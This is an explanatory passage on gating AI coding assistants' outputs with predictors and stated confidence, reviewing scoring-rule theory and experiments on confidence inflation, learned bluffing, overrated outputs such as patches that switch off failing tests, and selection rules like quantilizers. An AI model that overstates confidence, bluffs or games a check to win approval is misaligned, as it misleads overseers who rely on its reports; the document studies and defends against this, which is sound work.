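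Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor *performatively stable* if retraining on the outcomes it produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable predictor if outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the predictor and the error measure meets certain smoothness and curvature conditions. In the example, each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 75%.

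A stable predictor can still be harmful. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the predictor. The company's records would match the predictor's scores perfectly, but only because the scores had changed what reviewers did.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to remove the advantage of steering. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing in its training may reward or select it for the effects of using its predictions. Developers therefore may not choose between versions by their error after deployment. In the example, this rule would stop the company from choosing the predictor that gives 83%.

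The rule alone would not stop ordinary retraining from drifting to 75%, because it lets developers add observed outcomes to the dataset for a later training run. Bengio and colleagues address this separately by treating each published prediction as a possible cause of what follows. The predictor could then estimate how many patches reviewers would keep if they saw a score of 75%, or no score at all. Training it to do this would require records of which score reviewers saw, ideally including cases where they saw none.

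The proposal is theoretical and sets requirements for a training method but doesn't supply a complete one. Its main theorem is that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare at every level of training error and training doesn't greatly raise their share. Bengio and colleagues argue for both conditions but don't measure them. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, such as those a predictor makes because the gate's records are incomplete.

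Forbidding selection on later outcomes often rules out the best evidence of which predictor works. The coding company can make up for much of this loss by using withheld tests to choose between predictors, on patches that it selects independently of the scores. A predictor can't change whether a finished patch passes such a test, so it can do well only by forecasting the result.

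## Can a model's own stated confidence serve as the gate?

Instead of using a separate predictor, a developer could ask the coding assistant how likely each patch is to be correct, and ship the patches with a stated probability of at least 0.8. Training or selection may then favour high estimates over accurate ones, depending on what the developer rewards.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Suppose first that the developer rewards only the accuracy of the stated confidence. The assistant reports a confidence r, and the outcome ω is 1 if the patch is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The *Brier score* is −(r − ω)², so 0 is the best possible score and −1 the worst. If the patch's true chance of being correct is p, the expected score is

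−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is highest when r = p. For a patch with a 70% chance, a report of 0.7 scores −0.21 on average and a report of 0.9 scores −0.25. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if the true probability is always the single best report. Some reasonable-looking rules are not strictly proper. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between r and ω, the best report for the same patch would be 1.

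Training on a strictly proper score favours reports close to the true chance, p, as far as the model has information about it. This happens even if the model has no access to p itself and does no reasoning about the score.

### Adding a reward for approval

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study what happens when the model also gains from approval. If q(r) is the chance that the gate approves a report of r, the expected reward is, apart from a constant,

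V(r) = −w_C(r − p)² + w_A · q(r)

where w_C is the weight on accuracy and w_A is the value of approval, called the stake below. (The original formula also multiplies the stake by the task's reward, which is set to 1 here.)

Suppose the chance of approval rises in proportion to the report, so that q(r) = r. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2w_C(r − p) + w_A = 0, so the best report is

r = p + w_A/(2w_C)

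or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With an accuracy weight of 1 and a stake of 0.04, the best report is always 0.02 too high. A developer who knew the weights could simply subtract 0.02. But this is a poor gate, because it approves a patch with a 30% chance of being correct about a third of the time.

Now suppose the gate approves every report of at least 0.8 and nothing else. For a patch with p below 0.8, an honest report gets no approval. A report of exactly 0.8 gets approval and costs w_C(0.8 − p)² in accuracy, and going above 0.8 would only cost more. The best report is therefore 0.8 whenever

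w_A > w_C(0.8 − p)²

With the same weights as before, this holds whenever 0.8 − p is less than 0.2, so the model reports 0.8 for every patch with a true chance between 0.6 and 0.8. The stake that raised reports by 0.02 under proportional approval now raises some of them by almost 0.2.

If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, honest reports would give an acceptance rate of 20% and a precision of 90%. With inflated reports, the acceptance rate is 40% and the precision 80%. A developer who compared only average precision with the threshold would see nothing wrong, although half of the accepted patches fall short of the intended standard. Among patches reported at exactly 0.8, 70% are correct, an overstatement of 0.1. Lovén and colleagues show that the number of outcomes needed to detect an overstatement grows with the inverse square of its size. By their formula, about 600 outcomes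 are enough to detect one of 0.1, with a 5% risk of error in either direction.

The developer can sometimes correct for the inflation by raising the threshold. Lovén and colleagues prove that the right threshold is the intended standard plus √(w_A/w_C), here 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The model then reports 1 for patches with a true chance of at least 0.8 and reports honestly on the rest, so the gate accepts exactly the right patches even though the accepted reports are false. With any larger stake, no threshold would work, because reports can't go above 1. The developer must also know the stake, and it must be the same for every task.

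Training may not always lead to the report that earns the most reward. With a sharp approval threshold at 0.8, raising a report from 0.65 to 0.66 lowers the accuracy score and still doesn't win approval, so a model that starts out honest can stay honest if training involves only small changes to its reports. If its reports vary enough that some reach 0.8 by chance, training can reinforce those.

### Three goals that conflict

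Lovén and colleagues also prove that a model can't fully meet three goals at once:

- **Helpfulness:** it always chooses the action with the highest task reward.
- **Calibration:** it reports the true chance of success for every action.
- **Autonomy:** the gate approves everything it does.

The proof assumes that for some tasks, the most helpful action has a chance of success below the threshold. An honest report of that chance is also below the threshold, so the gate doesn't fully approve the action. The model can avoid this only by overstating its confidence or by choosing a less helpful action, such as fixing only the simplest part of a bug. Under a sharp threshold, any two of honesty, helpfulness and full approval can be achieved together, though combining honesty with full approval requires every task to have some action safe enough to pass.

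This result is nearly true by definition, since a gate that rejects some honest reports can't approve everything. The proof doesn't use the approval reward. The paper's inflation formulas are more informative, because they predict which reports will be wrong and by how much.

The theorem also uses a stricter definition of calibration than usual. If 85% of all patches are correct, an assistant that reports 0.85 every time is calibrated in the ordinary sense and always passes a gate set at 0.8.

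### The experiment with 540 configurations

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions with best-of-n on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used 100 questions with checkable answers, 40 in arithmetic, 30 on facts and 30 in programming. For each question, the selection rule computed

−w_C(r − ω)² + w_A · (1 if r is at least the threshold, otherwise 0)

for every answer and chose the highest. The researchers tried six values of n from 1 to 32, six sizes of approval bonus from 0 to 4 times the accuracy weight, three thresholds and five random seeds, which makes 540 configurations.

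In one model, stated confidence could not have served as the gate, because it was 1.0 for 93% of selected answers and 0.95 for the rest, whether or not the answers were right. The researchers had planned to use it, but used the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities instead.

In the table, a question is "hard" if the model's success rate on it was below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, 72 of the 100 questions were hard. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

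| Comparison | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 against a single answer, no bonus | Average squared error of confidence fell by 50% | d = 1.31 |
| Largest bonus against none, best of 32 | Squared error rose by 41% | d = 1.10 |
| Increasing bonuses, hard questions | Overstatement rose, then levelled off | Rank correlation 0.89 |
| Bonus against single answers, hard questions | Share of confidences between 0.7 and 0.8 rose from 19% to 66% | 47 percentage points |
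| Hard against other questions, with a bonus | Much more overstatement on hard questions | d = 5.35 |

All five results were statistically significant and also held for two other open models with 9 billion parameters. However, the largest effect is not evidence about the bonus. The difference between hard and other questions was even larger (d = 6.47) when the researchers picked answers at random, because the model was already overconfident on hard questions. The effects of the bonus disappeared under random selection, as expected.

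The remaining results are unsurprising, since a rule that adds a bonus to answers with a confidence above 0.7 will choose more of them. The rule also used the correct answers, which a deployed system would not have. Even with the largest bonus, the selected answers had a lower squared error (about 0.39) than single answers (about 0.55). The experiment confirms that selection follows the formula, but it can't show whether a model would learn to overstate its confidence, because the researchers didn't train any model on this reward.

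If nothing rewards approval (w_A = 0), the inflation formulas predict honest reports. A model that nobody has trained or selected on approval may still be overconfident for other reasons, but a developer could correct that by recalibrating its reports on labelled examples. Developers can also reward approval unintentionally, for example by fine-tuning the assistant on patches that passed the gate, or by keeping whichever version of its instructions gets the most patches accepted.

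### When only the chosen output gets a score

A predictor with no stake in approval can still benefit from dishonest reports if the developer scores it only on the outputs that get used. Suppose a predictor compares two patches for the same bug, one with a 50% chance of being correct and one with a 25% chance. The developer ships the patch with the higher reported probability and scores the predictor on that patch alone, using a negated Brier score (higher is better). If the predictor reports both probabilities honestly, its expected score is −0.25. If it reports 0.2 for the better patch and 0.25 for the worse one, the developer ships the worse one, and the expected score rises to about −0.19 because that patch's outcome is easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives this example with a different scoring rule.

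A gate that judges one patch at a time has a similar problem. If rejected patches score 0, rejection is at least as good as any Brier score an accepted patch could earn, so the best policy is to report a confidence just below the threshold for every patch. If accepted patches get an extra 1 point, the best policy is instead to get every patch accepted. Adding a constant makes no difference when every report is scored, including those for rejected patches.

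*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives another example. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher forecast chance of profit, and pays an expert for improving on the existing forecast for the option it chooses. The existing forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two fifths. The expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns an expected 2/9 for correcting its forecast.

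Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If a fixed rule picks one option based on a single expert's forecasts, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option the expert's uniquely best choice. Chen and colleagues show that the developer can solve the problem by randomising the decision, so that every option has some chance of being chosen, and dividing the score by that chance. For example, the company could test a random 5% of rejected patches and multiply their scores by 20. The expected score is then the same as if it had tested every patch, so rejection no longer affects it. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly if any question might be marked and the rarely marked ones count for more.

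If the only way to learn an option's outcome is to act on it, randomising means the decision maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse. The chance of doing so can be very small, but then a few rare scores become very large. Withheld tests avoid this problem for patches.

*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes competition between predictors as a way to avoid randomising. Two or more predictors get scores that always add up to zero, so one gains only when another loses. In equilibrium, each expects a score of zero, and the decision maker can always pick the best option. A developer would still have to ensure that training reaches such an equilibrium.

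In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action that the decision maker then always takes. They prove that a payment scheme that encourages good recommendations can strictly reward honesty only about the action's expected value to the decision maker. Paying for accuracy about anything else makes predictable actions more attractive to the expert. If the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and a bad one has a single certain outcome, a common version of the Brier score pays the expert 0.1 on average for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one. Their solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the result, so that the expert gains only when the decision maker does.

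### Changing what the model gains from approval

The idea of shares suggests a simple change to the gate's reward. In the formula by Lovén and colleagues, approval never costs the model anything, even if the approved output turns out to be wrong. Suppose that instead an accepted correct patch earns 1, an accepted wrong patch earns −4 and a rejected patch earns 0. Acceptance is then worth

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

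on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. Approval is now worth having only for patches that meet the gate's standard, so honest reports are best even with the approval reward. For a threshold t, the penalty for a wrong patch has to be t/(1 − t). The gate will still reject some patches, so the conflict between the three goals remains, but the incentive to overstate disappears.

This works only if the developer controls the reward and eventually learns whether accepted patches were correct. Sometimes the predictor has an outside stake in the decision. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) gives the example of a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The mayor consults a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner, and can restore honesty by paying the forecaster an amount that cancels the benefit of a rainy forecast.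 In the earlier gate example, the developer could add 0.04 to the reward for every rejected patch, so that the model no longer gains from approval. Boutilier notes that this requires knowing the expert's stake. If the decision maker knows only bounds on the stake, those bounds limit how far the expert will misreport and how much the decision will suffer.

Lovén and colleagues suggest having one part of the system act and another, a critic, report the confidence. The critic's reward depends only on its accuracy, not on whether a patch is approved. The critic needs as much knowledge of the task as the acting part has, and small errors matter more than its Brier score suggests. An error of 0.05 worsens the expected score by only 0.0025, but it can put every patch within 0.05 of the threshold on the wrong side. The proof also assumes that the acting part keeps choosing the most helpful action.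 If developers train it on the critic's approval, it may learn to write patches that the critic overrates, as the generator did when Yeung and Ramaswamy trained it on a probe's score.

The developer can also set rules in advance that list the tasks the assistant may handle alone and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. Lovén and colleagues show that this preserves helpfulness and calibration but reduces the assistant's autonomy somewhat. However, they assume that something enforces honest confidence reports on the tasks the assistant keeps, and that the person or model taking over the others does them well. The rules therefore protect the system mainly by making it rely less on stated confidence.

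### When training teaches a model to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) provide direct evidence from training in *Honesty Is a Race*. They asked models whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. It could also answer "correct", which was rewarded without a check, so bluffing that a buggy function was correct was always rewarded.

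Let b be the payment for "correct", r the payment for a valid counterexample, and p the share of the model's counterexamples that are valid. The training algorithm, GRPO, resembles RLOO in comparing each answer's reward with the average for its group. On a buggy function, a bluff earns b and an honest attempt earns pr on average, so training should favour honesty when

pr/b > 1

One of the models gave valid counterexamples in 73.5% of its attempts, so honesty should be the better strategy if the reward for a valid counterexample is at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

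Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven conditions with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Besides the Python functions, they used mathematics problems and logic puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. In no run with a ratio above 1 did honesty end at 20% or less, their definition of collapse. (Honesty is the share of buggy functions that the model calls buggy, or the equivalent for the other tasks.)

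Some runs that started with a ratio slightly below 1 also recovered, because training improved the model's honest attempts. On one set of puzzles with a starting ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then rose to between 68% and 85%. The success rate of attempts had increased from 77% to about 87%, which brought the ratio above 1. Control runs rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start but no added reward for improvement. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below 1, honesty survived in five of the checked runs and collapsed in all nine random-reward runs.

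The simple rule leaves out functions that are correct. Training on them also favours the answer "correct", and this carries over to buggy functions. With a ratio of 1.25, both code models at first almost stopped reporting bugs and were still recovering when training ended. Rewarding counterexamples too much causes the opposite error. With a ratio of 3, the two models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions, compared with 80% and 74% before training. With a ratio of 2, they recognised 79% and 78%. These figures come from one run per model and ratio, so they don't locate the best ratio precisely.

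Giving a larger reward at first and a smaller one later also helped. On harder puzzles, three runs that started from a model already trained to give valid proofs ended with 78% to 82% honesty. Three runs that used the smaller reward from the start ended with 20% to 47%.

Penalising wrong answers, as the modified gate reward does, can train a model to decline nearly every problem, even when the reward makes honesty optimal for each one. This happened on the mathematics problems, where the model earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, 70% of its answers were correct. After training with a penalty of about 9, the value t/(1 − t) gives for a gate at 0.9, it answered at most 3% of the problems in both runs. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering.

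Bottman and Oblomkov also checked whether the bluffing models still represented the truth internally. Before training on the puzzles, they fitted a probe to predict from the model's activations whether a puzzle's conclusion followed. They then applied the unchanged probe to ten models whose honesty had collapsed, and its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99. The probe could therefore still rank most puzzles whose conclusion followed above those whose conclusion didn't, even though the models now gave the same answer to almost all of them.

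However, the probe's original threshold no longer worked in the collapsed models, where it classified between 55% and 98% of the false conclusions as true. A gate using that threshold would have accepted many of the bluffs, but recalibrating it on a few new labelled puzzles could have let it reject most of them. In models that stayed honest or recovered, the old threshold was still right at least 91% of the time. The probe's ranking may have survived because the reward never depended on the probe. The researchers tested the probe only on the simpler puzzles with one small model.

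## Which selection rules limit the damage?

A developer can score outputs with a probe, a reward model or the model's own stated confidence, but still needs a rule for using the scores to pick one. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring output, so one badly overrated output is enough to spoil the result. Other rules depend less on the top of the ranking.

Suppose that for one bug, 40% of the assistant's patches are correct and get a score of 0.8 from the predictor, while 59.9% are wrong and get 0.3. The other 0.1% switch off the failing test and get a score of 1. Best-of-n returns one of these overrated patches whenever it draws one, which happens 9.5% of the time with n = 100 and 63% of the time with n = 1,000.

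### Spreading the choice over several outputs

*Soft best-of-n* draws n outputs and then picks one at random, with higher-scored outputs more likely to win. Output i, with score s_i, has the probability

e^(λ·s_i) / (sum of e^(λ·s_j) over all n outputs)

If λ is 0, every output is equally likely to be selected, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 10, a patch that scores 1 is about 7.4 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.8. But a batch of 1,000 contains about 400 patches that score 0.8, so a single overrated patch is rarely selected.

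A *quantilizer* takes the top share q of the outputs and returns one of them at random. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for software agents in general. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A developer can approximate a quantilizer for a language model by drawing n outputs, keeping the q·n with the highest scores, and picking one of them at random.

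The table gives the results for the example, with λ = 10 and q = 0.1.

| Rule | Overrated patch, n = 100 | Overrated patch, n = 1,000 | Correct patch, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random patch | 0.1% | 0.1% | 40% |
| Best-of-n | 9.5% | 63% | 37% |
| Soft best-of-n | 1.5% | 1.8% | 97% |
| Quantilizer | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99% |

The quantilizer's 1% follows from a guarantee that holds for any predictor. In the ideal version, which ranks everything the generator might write, selection can make an output at most 1/q times as likely as before. A gate that accepts a share q of outputs has the same bound. If the predictor does not account for some kind of harm, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be without selection. A quantilizer also gets the highest average score possible under this limit, because it makes the top outputs 1/q times as likely and never selects the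 rest.

The guarantee is much weaker for an agent that makes many selections in a row. *Explained simply quantilizers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that correlations between separate episodes can multiply into something worse. If a harmful plan takes five particular steps and the agent quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1, each step can become 10 times as likely, and the whole plan 100,000 times as likely. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the same forum, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic for choosing among a language model's outputs, where approximating a quantilizer takes a few lines of code, but the argument for using one still rests on a proof rather than a measured result.

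Soft best-of-n has no such guarantee if it uses raw scores. If the overrated patches scored 2 instead of 1, soft best-of-1,000 would return one 63% of the time, as often as ordinary best-of-n, because exponential weighting makes one extreme score outweigh all the others. Replacing each score with its percentile, between 0 and 1, prevents this. With λ = 10, any output is then at most about 10 times as likely as it would be without selection, even when n is very large.

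The developer could also draw fewer patches. Plain best-of-10, like the quantilizer, can make an output at most 10 times as likely. In the example, it returns an overrated patch 1.0% of the time and a correct one 98.4% of the time, using a hundredth of the compute. The quantilizer picks higher-ranked patches, with an average percentile of 0.95 against 0.91 for best-of-10.

A limit of this kind also applies to good outputs. If only 1% of the patches were correct, no rule with a limit of 10 could return a correct patch more than 10% of the time, even with a perfect predictor.

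### Tuning with labelled outputs

Every one of these rules has a setting that controls how hard it selects. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called *HedgeTune* to choose it. The developer needs a sample of outputs with both the predictor's score and a measure of true success, which could come from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Replace each score with its percentile u.
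2. Use the labels to estimate r(u), the average true success at each percentile.
3. Find the setting at which expected true success stops rising.

For best-of-n, expected true success is the integral of r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹. Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

and HedgeTune rounds the solution to a whole number. For soft best-of-n, the developer fixes n and tunes λ. The condition is then that percentile and true success have zero covariance among the selected outputs. In other words, the developer should stop sharpening the selection once a higher score no longer goes with a better output.

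Suppose r(u) = 0.4 + 0.5u − 0.4u⁵⁰, so the true success rate rises to 85% near the 93rd percentile and then falls to 50% at the top. The equation gives an optimal n of 8.2. Best-of-8 succeeds 79% of the time, compared with 64% for a single output and 63% for best-of-100.

HedgeTune relies on the theorem that true success changes direction at most once as selection gets harder. That is not true in general, so the solution could be a low point or only one of several peaks. Comparing the estimated success rates at each n directly is safer. Khalaf and colleagues also note that an ordinary search over settings finds a good one. With any of these methods, the developer has to repeat the tuning when the generator changes, and one setting for all prompts will still be too hard for some and too soft for others.

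The same paper introduces *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and uses the result as n in best-of-n. It aims for the highest average score at a given KL divergence. Soft best-of-n approaches this ideal only when n is large, while Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of it with a single setting, provided that scores are uniformly distributed. This makes it an efficient way to approximate the result of training with a KL penalty, but it doesn't by itself protect against overrated outputs. In the example, with an average of 100 draws, it would return an overrated output 9.5% of the time, the same rate as best-of-100. In the paper's experiments, true reward under Best-of-Poisson eventually fell as the average number of draws grew.

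Khalaf and colleagues first tested tuning λ in soft best-of-n on 60,000 summaries of one text. Their predictor was right except among its top scores, where they reversed the relationship between score and true reward. When they reversed it for the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. They also trained small reward models on a gold model's preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where harder selection reduced quality, tuned soft best-of-n reached peak quality and stayed there. Where the predictor conflicted with true quality throughout, the best λ was 0, which means not selecting at all.

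These results show that tuning works, but they support soft selection less strongly. A developer with labels can usually get close to the same peak by using ordinary best-of-n with a smaller n, which takes less compute. Soft selection makes more sense when the outputs already exist, or when the developer wants to adjust the selection strength more finely than whole-number values of n allow.

### Softer selection on a robot

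Khattar and colleagues also tested soft best-of-n in robot experiments, where bad choices cause physical accidents. At each decision, a simulator with deliberate errors scored 75 candidate movements. The researchers tried four levels of softness on all 60 tasks. The table gives the level they highlight for each kind of error. These levels are 2, 8 and 16, ordered from softest to sharpest.

| Error in the simulator | Level | Completed safely, hard → soft | Safety violations, hard → soft |
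|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object positions | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |

Softer selection looks more useful for errors in how the arm moves than for errors in where objects are. No level was best for both measures under every error, and the softest level, 0.5, lost most of the benefit of selecting. Each figure comes from 600 runs. Picking the best of four levels on the same tasks makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

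Soft selection with a flawed simulator safely completed up to 53.0% of runs, compared with 49.8% for always taking the top-scored movement with an accurate simulator. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, avoiding overrated movements can't fully explain soft selection's advantage, because an accurate simulator has no errors to avoid. The score covers only the next five control steps, so the top-scored movement may not be the best one for the task.

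Khattar and colleagues also changed the relative weight of safety and task progress in the score. On the hardest human-safety tasks with the arm that responds too strongly, safe completion rose from 80% to 86% between n = 30 and n = 75 with the new weights, whereas ordinary selection had lost quality over that range. But across the 57 tasks not used to fit the weights, the change made little difference for that arm and worsened both safe completion and violations for the arm that responds too weakly. With wrong object positions, it increased both safe completions and violations, even on the tasks used for fitting.

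### Stopping early without labels

Labels are expensive, and Yano and colleagues try to do without them. Their method estimates, for each prompt separately, when further draws will start to do harm:

1. Draw at least 32 outputs and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores.
3. Treat the component with the higher mean as the correct outputs and the other as the wrong ones.
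4. If the "wrong" component has the larger spread, calculate the crossover n* from the fitted means and spreads.
5. Stop if the number of outputs drawn has reached n*. Otherwise draw another and refit, up to the planned budget.
6. Return the highest-scored output so far.

The fit takes almost no compute compared with generating outputs. Yano and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and programming problems with budgets of up to 8,192 outputs. The table shows accuracy for the problems on which best-of-n got worse with more draws.

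| Reward model | 32 outputs | 8,192 outputs | Early stopping, budget 8,192 | Compute saved over all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The method recovered only 29% to 44% of the accuracy lost after 32 outputs. Stopping at 32 would have been much better for these problems, but a developer can't identify them without labels. Across all problems, going from 32 outputs to 8,192 raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points. Early stopping barely changed that overall accuracy. The largest difference was a gain of 0.7 points for the Allen Institute model, so the method's main benefit is saving compute.

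The method fails when wrong outputs score higher on average than correct ones, because it then swaps the labels of the two components. If the wrong outputs also have the larger spread, it never stops drawing, although every extra draw does harm. If the correct outputs have the larger spread, success would first fall and then recover with more draws, and the method may stop before the recovery.

According to Yano and colleagues, the combination that makes stopping harmful occurred in only 1.4% of cases. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1 reduces this to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share of cases in which stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

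A more common problem may be that the two components don't correspond to right and wrong answers. Yano and colleagues found that the scores of correct answers often have a long tail towards low values. Fitting two normal distributions to a single group of this shape will tend to produce a narrow one near the top and a wide one below it, which is the pattern that permits stopping. The paper acknowledges that scores far from the assumed shape need more study. The method also checks its stopping condition after every draw, and n* is very sensitive to errors in the estimated spreads, so the method has many chances to stop because of a lucky fit.

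### Pessimism by rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues keep the number of draws separate from the strength of selection. Their algorithm multiplies the generator's probability for each output by the weight

max(0, (s − c)/β)

where s is the output's score, β sets the strength, and c is a cutoff chosen so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N outputs, score them, and find the c that makes their average weight 1.
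2. Calculate M, the weight that an output with the highest possible score would have.
3. Draw new outputs one at a time, and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by M.
4. Return the first accepted output. If none of N is accepted, return one more draw unchecked.

In the patch example with β = 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.55 and M is about 4.5. The algorithm accepts every overrated patch it draws, 55% of the correct ones and none of the others. It takes 4.5 draws on average to accept a patch, and the accepted patch is overrated only 0.4% of the time.

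This also explains why a larger N does no harm. In best-of-N, each extra draw is another chance to pick an overrated output. The rejection algorithm stops at the first output it accepts, and a larger N only makes the cutoff more accurate and reduces the chance of accepting nothing. No output can become more than about M times as likely, whatever N is. An output's weight also grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. If the overrated patches scored 2 instead of 1, the algorithm would return one of them 1.4% of the time, compared with 63% for soft best-of-1,000 on raw scores.

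The term *pessimism* comes from reinforcement learning, where it means distrusting estimates based on little data. Here the algorithm maximises the average score minus β times the *chi-squared divergence*, which penalises large increases in an output's probability much more heavily than the KL divergence does. Outputs that the generator rarely writes contribute little to the predictor's measured error, so the predictor's mistakes on them could cause the most harm when their probability increases greatly.

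With ε for the predictor's typical error and C for the rarity of good outputs, as in the earlier bound on best-of-N, the regret is at most a constant times

√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β

The best β is ε/√C, which makes the total proportional to ε. For C = 2.5 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed regret is about 0.016, compared with about 0.063 for best-of-N with the best choice of N. This takes about 160 outputs, while best-of-N would use about 40. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better from samples and scores alone. But developers rarely know C or ε, so in practice they have to tune β too. If performance starts out better than the guaranteed level, it can still fall as N grows, but not below that level.

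Huang and colleagues compared the algorithm with best-of-8,192 on GSM8K, using the small model Phi-3-Mini to generate answers. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single answer.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimism, best β |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-based, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-based, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
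| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism helped substantially only with the weakest reward model, and there it mostly brought accuracy back to the level of a single answer. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned β but not N. On harder mathematics and science questions, pessimism often did better on average, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because answers in these tests are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal in that case.

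### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

A limit on how much any output can gain holds back a rare excellent patch as much as a rare overrated one. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) make this objection to the rejection algorithm in *From Curiosity to Caution*, because they consider it too conservative. They instead try to identify which outputs have scores that should not be trusted.

Yu and colleagues' method, *caution*, trains a small network on ordinary, unlabeled outputs from the generator to predict some of the reward model's internal activations. The network should predict well on familiar kinds of output and badly on unusual ones, so the developer can use its error to measure how unfamiliar an output is. The developer puts the errors and scores on the same scale, subtracts λ times the error from each candidate's score, and returns the candidate with the highest result. Computing the penalty takes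 about as much compute per output as the scoring. Yu and colleagues prove that the method beats best-of-N in a simplified linear model, under fairly strong conditions.

They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the generator and OASST as the reward model, using up to N = 512 answers per question. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, then applied it to harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) as well. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

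| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and some of it on the other two sets. However, the reward model seems to have contributed little. In the bottom row, choosing the most familiar-looking answer regardless of its score worked almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two.

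Format may be part of the explanation. In one of the paper's two examples, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer was long and lacked the final line required by the prompt. In the other example, a short correct answer with the required line rose from 976th to first. A simple check for that line might have had a similar effect in these two cases. Length and format alone similarly explained most of what Kirin's probe achieved.

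A more accurate network isn't necessarily a better detector. Larger networks predicted the activations with about half the error of the smaller ones, but gave lower accuracy at N = 512 (78% to 80%, against 81% to 82%). Yu and colleagues explain that a network that predicts well even on unusual outputs no longer distinguishes them from ordinary ones. What the network predicts also matters. When they used a random network's activations as the target instead of the reward model's, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best caution setting.

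An older way to find untrustworthy scores is to use an *ensemble*, a set of several predictors. The developer scores each output with all of them and uses the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty when they disagree. Khalaf and colleagues list ensembles among earlier remedies that have had varying success. If five predictors each had an independent 10% chance of overrating a certain bad patch, all five would overrate it only once in 100,000 cases. But predictors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. When Wolf and colleagues trained a generator on the lower of two ordinary probes' scores, for instance, the share of puzzles on the overused topic barely fell.

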